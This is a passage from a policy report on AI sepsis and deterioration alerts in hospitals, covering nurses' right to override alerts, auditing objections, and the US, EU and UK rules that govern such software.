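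Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions' *AI and Technology* (2025) has a similar gap. Under this agreement, AI should complement clinical judgement, with "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but the agreement doesn't define "appropriate". The negotiators moved "corrective action", a term for discipline, out of the main text and into a list of topics that a joint task force may discuss. The task force has five members from each side and can make recommendations.

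Nurses continued to win such clauses in 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that a tentative deal for more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian included safeguards on AI for the first time. According to NYSNA, the nurses' union, a later contract at the system's Brooklyn Methodist hospital has provisions to protect nurses' clinical judgement. *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026) reports that nurses at Allegheny General won guardrails that autumn.

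A more useful clause could let any nurse pause a specified treatment if she has examined the patient, recorded her reason and called a named decision-maker. It could also require the decision-maker to answer within a fixed time, and bar discipline for a reasonable decision even if it turned out to be wrong.

### The case for limiting overrides

Hospitals have good reasons to limit clinicians' discretion to override alerts. Smith notes in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts*, written for the American Medical Association, that sepsis can develop quickly and leaves doctors little time to start antibiotics. A nurse who pauses treatment to find a doctor may use up much of that time, and her patient bears the risk if she is wrong.

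Clinicians' judgement also varies. Before the hospital with the nurse-led sepsis policy made its changes, 25% of its patients with severe sepsis died, and staff often didn't complete the bundle. American Nurse reports that the improvement team blamed varied practice among physicians, inconsistent use of guidelines and poor knowledge of the bundle. A protocol is most helpful when the person on duty has the least knowledge. *Team Up Against Sepsis*, from the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses, reports that a project to make nurses in one emergency department follow the sepsis bundle more consistently cut the time from alert to antibiotics by 64.2%. That was a before-and-after project, and faster antibiotics don't benefit patients who don't need them, but the reduction was large.

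A third reason is that a right to override would also protect clinicians who override carelessly. The California Hospital Association opposed a state bill that would have barred hospitals from punishing an override even when a patient was harmed, and the governor vetoed it in September 2026 (California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega, D-Hayward)*). If a nurse ignored a true alert without checking on the patient, most people would want the hospital to be able to discipline the nurse.

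These are reasons to put conditions on overrides rather than forbidding them. A hospital can get most of the speed by making the first steps automatic while still letting staff stop them. Drawing blood while the nurse calls a doctor has little downside. The guidelines' three-hour limit for possible sepsis without shock leaves plenty of time for a phone call, but the one-hour target for shock means staff must resolve a disagreement within minutes.

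Clinicians' uneven judgement is also a weak reason to make them obey alerts, because the people who write and enforce protocols make mistakes too. In Hart's account, the charge nurse was following the rules. Strict rules can even make judgement worse. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a hospital in Michigan, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Other clinicians warned that nurses will rely on the algorithm more if hospitals penalise overrides.

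The best rule therefore depends on the treatment. For simple steps that do little harm, such as repeating a set of vital signs, a nurse should normally comply and record her objection. She should be able to pause a large infusion or a drug with serious risks on her own authority while a doctor decides. Discipline should depend on whether she examined the patient, gave a reason and told someone. A nurse who did all three has protected the patient as well as she could, even if the alert was right. The hospital should apply the same test to a nurse who follows an alert despite an obvious danger, since otherwise it will remain safer for her to obey.

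### Checking whether the authority works

A compliance audit can miss whether nurses challenge alerts and how doctors respond. *Evaluation of Sepsis Alert Applications*, a project covering 34 hospitals, counts nurses as compliant if they tell the patient's provider about a sepsis alert within 60 minutes. That is a reasonable measure of communication, but a nurse who only reports the alert counts the same as one who argues against it or one whose objection the doctor ignores.

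The hospital should first measure how long disagreements last, from the nurse's objection to a decision by someone with authority. Suppose staff resolve 80 out of 100 disagreements within ten minutes, but the other 20, all at night, take more than an hour. The median would look excellent even though nurses on the night shift had almost no usable authority. The hospital should report the slowest tenth of cases and separate nights from days. It can also phone the on-call number at three in the morning to check who answers.

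The record also needs to include outcomes both when staff override an alert and when they follow one. An ordinary override log leaves out cases like Beebe's, in which a nurse objects but complies, so the record needs a "followed under protest" option.

| Decision after the objection | Cases | Had sepsis | Harm that reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff overrode the alert | 300 | 12 | 5 patients treated too late |
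| Staff complied | 200 | 10 | 8 patients harmed by unnecessary treatment |

The nurses were right about the absence of sepsis in 478 of the 500 cases, or 96%. If 80% of all alerts are false, they would have been right 80% of the time by objecting at random, so their objections carry information. Complying with the alerts harmed 8 patients unnecessarily, but 10 patients who had sepsis got treatment that the nurse would have delayed. Reviewers have to compare the severity of those 8 harms with the harm the delays would have caused before the hospital can decide whether to give nurses more or less authority.

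They should first read each record as it stood when the nurse objected, and only then learn what happened. They should keep objections to the prediction separate from objections to the treatment, because Hart could have been right about the fluids even if his patient had sepsis. A nurse can also override an alert without recording anything, by responding late, so the audit should include a sample of slow responses. Nogueira and Gleason describe a home-care nurse who began to delay her responses after three false alarms in a month.

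Retaliation is harder to count, because a year with no complaints may mean that managers treated everyone fairly or that nobody dared to complain. The hospital needs a reporting route outside the nurse's line of management, and it should track whether nurses who often object later get worse shifts, poor appraisals or more disciplinary warnings. It can also ask nurses in an anonymous survey whether they believe they may pause a sepsis protocol and what they think would happen if they were wrong. At UC Davis, a few dozen answers to the first question would have shown whether Beebe was alone in thinking the protocol was compulsory.

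Finally, objections have to reach someone who can fix the cause. If 30 of 40 alerts for leukaemia patients prove false, the people who maintain the model should investigate whether it misreads their white cell counts. If nurses keep stopping fluids for dialysis patients, the committee that wrote the protocol should hear about it, since retraining the model wouldn't help. Both groups also need to hear about missed cases, where no alert fired. Beebe told the union's magazine that the sepsis warning never went off for some patients she had sent to intensive care. Each report should get a reply by a set date, with either a change or a reason for not making one, because nurses who never hear back will stop reporting.

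## What law and accreditation require

The law does not require a hospital to audit its nurses' objections to alerts and answer each one. As of December 2026, none of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a hospital to show that an early-warning system makes no more errors than existing care. The rules come closer to requiring hospitals to train clinicians and give them authority to challenge alerts. The most explicit rules on this are in the EU's AI Act, but they don't yet apply to ward alerts.

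Many of the binding rules also apply to the company that makes the software. A hospital can therefore buy a lawful product and still not know whether the product is better than the score it already uses.

### When an alert is a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes decision-support software from the definition of a device only if the software meets all four of the law's criteria. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets these criteria roughly as follows.

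1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses ordinary medical information, such as a test result in the patient's record.
3. It gives a health professional options or recommendations, but not a specific diagnosis or instruction.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

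Early-warning alerts fail the fourth criterion because they are urgent. The FDA reasons that a clinician making a time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the advice, and that automation bias gets worse when people have to act fast. Its examples of devices include software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts a clinician, and software that looks for deterioration in hourly readings of heart rate and oxygen saturation.

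The time frame of a prediction can by itself determine whether the FDA intends to enforce its device rules. The agency doesn't intend to enforce them for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. Scores such as eCARTv5, which predict death or transfer to intensive care within a day, are clearly subject to enforcement.

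The sepsis example does not depend on machine learning, so a pop-up that fires when a patient meets two SIRS criteria also seems to be a device. A nurse who adds up a NEWS2 score on paper, however, is not using software.

The fourth criterion only determines which software the FDA oversees. It is the closest US device law comes to the idea of challenging an alert, but it doesn't give anyone a right to do so. A company with a non-urgent product can stay outside the device rules by showing clinicians the inputs, the validation results and any missing data. The maker of a sepsis alert should show them too, but doing so won't exempt the product.

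### What changed in 2026

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA said that software giving a risk score or probability for a condition should be regulated as a device, MedTech Dive reported. The agency replaced that guidance on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review, and reissued the new version with a small correction on January 29.

The new guidance is looser for some products. Software that gives only one recommendation used to fail the third criterion. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The agency also no longer treats urgency as a reason to fail the third criterion. But FDA officials Faruq and Deoras confirm in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), slides for a public briefing, that urgency still counts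 under the fourth criterion, so neither change helps a sepsis alert.

The guidance is not binding, but it sets out how the FDA interprets a statute that is. A company could argue that its alert meets all four criteria, but it would be arguing against one of the agency's published examples.

Many companies have sold sepsis tools as general decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). A hospital shouldn't assume the FDA has reviewed the evidence for an alert just because other hospitals use it. The hospital can ask the supplier for the authorisation number and look up the FDA's decision.

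### The evidence for the Sepsis ImmunoScore

In April 2024, the FDA authorised an AI tool for sepsis for the first time, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from the Chicago company Prenosis. The score uses up to 22 inputs, including vital signs and blood tests, to place a patient in one of four risk categories.

Innolitics' *Sepsis ImmunoScore*, a copy of the FDA's decision summary, describes the main study, which used records and stored blood samples from patients at three hospitals that were not involved in training the algorithm. Three physicians reviewed each patient's chart, without seeing the score, and decided whether the patient had sepsis. The company's two main goals were an AUROC above 0.75 and a rise in the share of patients with sepsis from each score category to the next. The score met both goals, with an AUROC of 0.81.

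| Risk category | Patients | Had sepsis within 24 hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 232 | 7 | 3.0% |
| Medium | 157 | 20 | 12.7% |
| High | 276 | 101 | 36.6% |
| Very high | 33 | 23 | 69.7% |

These results are respectable, but they don't show whether the score meets a parity requirement. The study compared the score with a diagnosis that physicians made later from the whole chart. A test of parity would compare it with what the treating doctors did at the time, or with NEWS on the same patients. The company could meet both of its goals even if the score did no better than the treating doctors or NEWS.

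Current care informed one part of the design, the boundary between low and medium risk. The developers set it so that half of the patients without sepsis would score above it, because half of such patients already get antibiotics within three hours of a blood culture, which they used as a measure of how much doctors overprescribe. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold. In the validation study, though, 322 of the 547 patients without sepsis (59%) scored above the boundary, as did 144 of the 151 with sepsis (95%). To judge whether that matches current care, one would also need to know how many of those 151 patients were treated promptly by doctors without the algorithm.

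The FDA's reviewers were concerned about the seven patients with sepsis whom the score put in the low-risk category, since a low score could delay treatment. They were reassured that none of the seven died in hospital and only one went to intensive care within 24 hours. But these patients' doctors had no score to look at. Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues acknowledge in the published study, *FDA-Authorized AI/ML Tool for Sepsis Prediction*, that they didn't assess the score's effect on clinical decisions. The Ohio State experiment gives some reason to worry that a doctor who saw "sepsis unlikely" would have waited to treat the patient.

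The ImmunoScore is also not an early-warning system. A clinician orders it, like a laboratory test, for a patient with suspected sepsis and a blood culture on order. Of the 151 patients with sepsis, 99 already had it when the score would have arrived. Bhargava and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting those cases and 0.76 for predicting the other 52 (confidence interval 0.68 to 0.84). According to the FDA's summary, the product is not for continuous monitoring or alerts. The ImmunoScore's authorisation is therefore weak support for any system that monitors a whole ward.

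### What makers of sepsis software must now show

With the ImmunoScore, the FDA (2024) created a new class of device, and its conditions bind any company that sells similar sepsis software. The company must:

- test the software on representative patients against a clinically justified reference diagnosis
- justify its performance goals clinically, and report results by site and for relevant demographic groups
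- show that the intended users can operate the software safely and interpret its results correctly
- describe on the label where the software may perform badly, and state that nobody should use it as the sole basis for judging sepsis
- monitor its performance after launch and have a procedure for telling users how well it is doing

The FDA's order lists overreliance on the software as a health risk and addresses it through user testing, labelling and on-screen information. The user testing could be valuable if it included misleading scores, as the Ohio State researchers recommend, but the order doesn't specify that. It also doesn't require the company to train hospital staff or to show that the software is at least as good as existing care.

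On April 30, 2026, the FDA cleared the first continuous AI monitor for sepsis, from Bayesian Health. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* gives results for 7,732 encounters at four hospitals. The system flagged 79.4% of encounters with sepsis and did not flag 89.5% of those without it. Of all its flags, 11.7% were correct.

Bayesian Health used the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. This does not test whether the device matches a hospital's current care. Here the existing product was the ImmunoScore, whose label excludes continuous monitoring. Innolitics lists the clinical study's comparator as "not applicable".

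CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports company officials' claim that the system detects sepsis before clinicians suspect it. But its inputs include medications, procedures and orders for specialist consultations, which may already reflect a clinician's suspicion, so a hospital considering the system should ask how well it performs using only data recorded before the first such order.

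Clearance is still useful because someone outside the company has examined the validation study, and the company has to disclose the results on the label. It also extends beyond sepsis products, as AgileMD (2024) announced a clearance for the eCART deterioration score. But a hospital that wants to know whether a cleared product beats NEWS on its own wards has to compare the two itself.

### Disclosure rules that are about to end

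A second set of federal rules applies to electronic record systems. Hospitals need certified record software to take part in some Medicare programmes, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) is responsible for certification. Since January 2025, developers of certified software that offers a predictive tool have had to give users 31 facts about it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says these include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, its known risks, the data it was trained on, and how well it performs. The disclosures are known as "AI model cards", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

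In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule, HTI-5, drops only 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. But it still removes the model card requirement, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC's reason for the rule as a whole is to reduce the burden on developers and providers.

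The official text of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) was due for publication on October 28. It takes effect 60 days later, on December 27, except for some parts that take effect on January 1, 2027. Model cards are therefore still compulsory in early December, but soon won't be.

The model cards never set a minimum level of performance, so a developer could comply even if it disclosed poor results. But they did give hospitals information to use in training, similar to Duke's one-page sheet, which warned staff where Sepsis Watch might be unreliable. A hospital can still demand this information in a contract, though a large hospital group will find that easier than a small rural hospital. Losing the model cards matters most for tools the FDA has never reviewed, because they have no FDA label to consult instead.

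### Discrimination and unequal errors

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including nearly all US hospitals. A 2024 regulation under it covers "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes both machine-learning systems and simple scores. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk that those tools lead to discrimination.

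This rule binds the hospital itself, unlike most rules on medical software. It applies to eCARTv5, for example, because age is one of the tool's 97 inputs. The rule doesn't ban such inputs, and using age may well improve predictions of deterioration for everyone.

The rule doesn't require equal error rates or a comparison with previous care. A hospital could also fulfill its duty to look for problem inputs and still miss a system that uses none of the listed characteristics but detects far fewer deteriorating patients in one group. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a system, but the hospital would have to measure the system's errors by group to notice the difference. Without model cards, some hospitals may struggle even to learn what the inputs are.

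### State laws on training and overriding

A California bill to protect clinicians who override alerts would have been the most direct legal support for training them to challenge alerts, but the governor vetoed it. Clinicians there have to rely on older, more general protections, such as the state's ban on retaliating against hospital staff who complain about the quality of care. That ban helps a nurse who reports a bad algorithm, but it is less clear that it helps one who declines to follow an alert.

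A Texas law fits the situation better, though legislators wrote it long before AI alerts were common. A nurse who believes in good faith that an instruction would make her violate her duty to a patient can ask for "safe harbor", a review by other nurses, and her employer may not punish her for asking. Adam Hart worked in Nevada, but a Texas nurse told to give fluids to a dialysis patient could use this procedure. She has to invoke it when she gets the instruction, which is hard to do in an emergency.

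New York state law requires hospitals to have protocols for recognising and treating severe sepsis, and to train clinical staff periodically to carry them out. The required training teaches staff to follow the protocol, but the rule does not seem to prevent hospitals from also using the sessions to have staff practise disagreeing with wrong alerts.

### The EU AI Act

Two articles of the EU's AI Act of 2024 come closest to the second requirement. Article 14 is addressed to the companies that supply high-risk AI systems. They must design each system so that the people overseeing it can:

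- understand what it can and can't do
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output in any particular situation
- intervene in its operation or stop it

Article 26 applies to organisations that use such systems, including hospitals. They must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the systems and keep their logs for at least six months.

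For a ward alert, this would mean that a hospital couldn't leave oversight to a nurse who had never learned how often the system is wrong, or who needed permission to ignore it and couldn't get an answer. "Support" arguably includes enough time. But the Act doesn't specify how much training is enough or require anyone to test whether it works. It also lets the hospital choose the overseer. A hospital might name a sepsis coordinator who works office hours and argue that it has complied, even though the night nurse has no authority.

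The Act does not require parity either. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the supplier must declare in the instructions for use. A system could comply and still be less accurate than NEWS2.

Under the EU AI Act, most machine-learning alerts would count as high-risk because they are medical devices that need an outside body's approval. The Act separately lists systems that triage emergency patients as high-risk. A plain NEWS2 calculator probably falls outside the Act, which doesn't cover software that only applies rules written by people.

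These duties were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for medical devices. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that EU negotiators agreed in May 2026, moves the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. The European Commission has also proposed reforming the device rules so that Articles 14 and 26 would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Hospitals therefore can't be sure that these duties, in their present form, will ever cover ward alerts.

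A broader duty, in Article 4, has applied since February 2025. It requires organisations to take measures to give staff who use AI a sufficient level of "AI literacy". In the omnibus, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on governments to encourage such training. A hospital could probably satisfy even the original article with a general course that doesn't cover false sepsis alerts.

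### Safety cases in the NHS

In the NHS in England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Both are mandatory under the Health and Social Care Act 2012 and cover simple electronic charts as well as AI systems. An alert that counts as a medical device must also meet the UK's device regulations.

Under DCB0160, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing clinical risks. The hospital keeps a log of hazards, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and decides what to do about it. It then writes a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

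Suppose a hospital in Leeds adds a machine-learning alert alongside NEWS2. One hazard is that a low score reassures a nurse whose patient is getting worse. The safety officer might record three controls: NEWS2 stays on, the screen never displays the words "low risk", and nurses practise with misleading scores. If the officer relies on training as a control, the hospital must be able to show that it took place.

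DCB0160 is flexible, and it is the only one of the binding rules that makes the hospital think through how its own staff might be misled. But it doesn't require error rates that match current care, specific training for ward staff or a right to override. The hospital decides whether the risks are tolerable, so a weak safety officer could accept a poor system.

### Accreditation and industry guidance

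The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor of US hospitals. Its standards matter because a hospital it accredits generally counts as meeting Medicare's conditions. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and CHAI, the coalition behind the sepsis testing framework, published guidance on the responsible use of AI. Its seven parts cover governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, voluntary reporting of safety events, risk and bias assessment, and staff education.

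The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can ignore it without losing accreditation. It recommends that hospitals check a tool's performance locally and train staff on its proper use and limits. It doesn't set a performance threshold or give clinicians a protected right to override the tool. The two organisations planned to follow it with playbooks and a voluntary certification.

Of these documents, only CHAI's separate framework for testing sepsis algorithms comes close to the first requirement, matching the standard of care, because it includes a non-inferiority assessment against expert clinicians. The framework sets no non-inferiority margin and is not binding, so a hospital that wants to use it has to choose a margin and write it into the purchase contract. The hospital could then enforce the requirement against the supplier, which no regulator currently offers.

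### Negligence

Negligence law requires a clinician to act with reasonable competence, whether she follows an alert or rejects it. If she doesn't, the patient still has to show that her failure caused the harm. In England, a court usually accepts a decision that a responsible body of professionals would support, if the reasoning is logical. US courts mostly rely on expert witnesses to say what a reasonable professional would have done, and the details vary by state.

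Following an alert is therefore not a complete defence. If Hart had given the fluids and the woman's lungs had filled, a lawyer could have asked why a competent nurse ignored a dialysis catheter in plain view. The lawyer could have cited the FDA's required label, which says the software must not be the sole basis for judging sepsis.

Rejecting an alert isn't negligent in itself, even if the alert was right. A nurse who examined the patient, found a good reason to doubt the alert and called a doctor is in a far better legal position than one who closed it unread. But the software logs the alert automatically and logs her reasoning only if she writes it down, so a patient who later sues will have the exact time of the warning, and the nurse may have no record of why she rejected it.

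Fear of a lawsuit probably still pushes clinicians to follow alerts, as the threat of discipline does. If following alerts becomes normal practice, ignoring one may also become harder to defend.

The hospital can be liable too, both for its employees' negligence and, in many places, for its own. A policy that forbids overrides, a night shift with nobody to answer the phone, or evidence that the hospital knew its alert missed many patients and did nothing could count against it. Lawsuits come after the harm, and each depends on its own facts, so they are a poor substitute for a rule that applies before launch.

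### The duties side by side

"None" in the table means that the source contains no specific duty of that kind for early-warning alerts.

| Source | Performance duty | Training duty | Override duty | Legal force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA conditions for sepsis software | test against a reference diagnosis and meet justified goals | none for hospitals; the maker tests whether users interpret results correctly | none; the label says not to rely on the software alone | binding on makers |
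| FDA decision-support guidance | none | none | none; clinicians' ability to review the advice helps decide what is a device | not binding, but interprets a binding statute |
| ONC model cards | disclose performance, with no minimum | none | none | binding on developers of certified software until the repeal takes effect |
| Section 1557 rule | reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination | none | none | binding on hospitals with federal funding |
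| New York sepsis rules | none | train staff to carry out the protocol | none | binding in New York |
| Texas safe harbor | none | none | no punishment for requesting a review in good faith | binding in Texas |
| California override bill | none | none | would have barred punishment for overrides | vetoed |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14, 15 and 26 | "appropriate" accuracy, which the supplier declares | overseers must have the necessary training | suppliers make overriding possible; hospitals give overseers authority | from December 2027 for emergency triage and August 2028 for medical devices |
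| DCB0160 | justify the remaining risk as acceptable | training for the safety officer; ward staff only if the hospital chooses it as a control | none | binding on the NHS in England |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | check and monitor locally | educate staff on use and limits | none | voluntary |
| CHAI sepsis testing framework | non-inferiority to expert clinicians, with no margin | none | none | voluntary |
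| Negligence law | reasonable care by clinicians and hospitals | none, but poor training can be evidence against a hospital | none; the clinician must act reasonably whether she follows or rejects the alert | binding, but applied only after harm |
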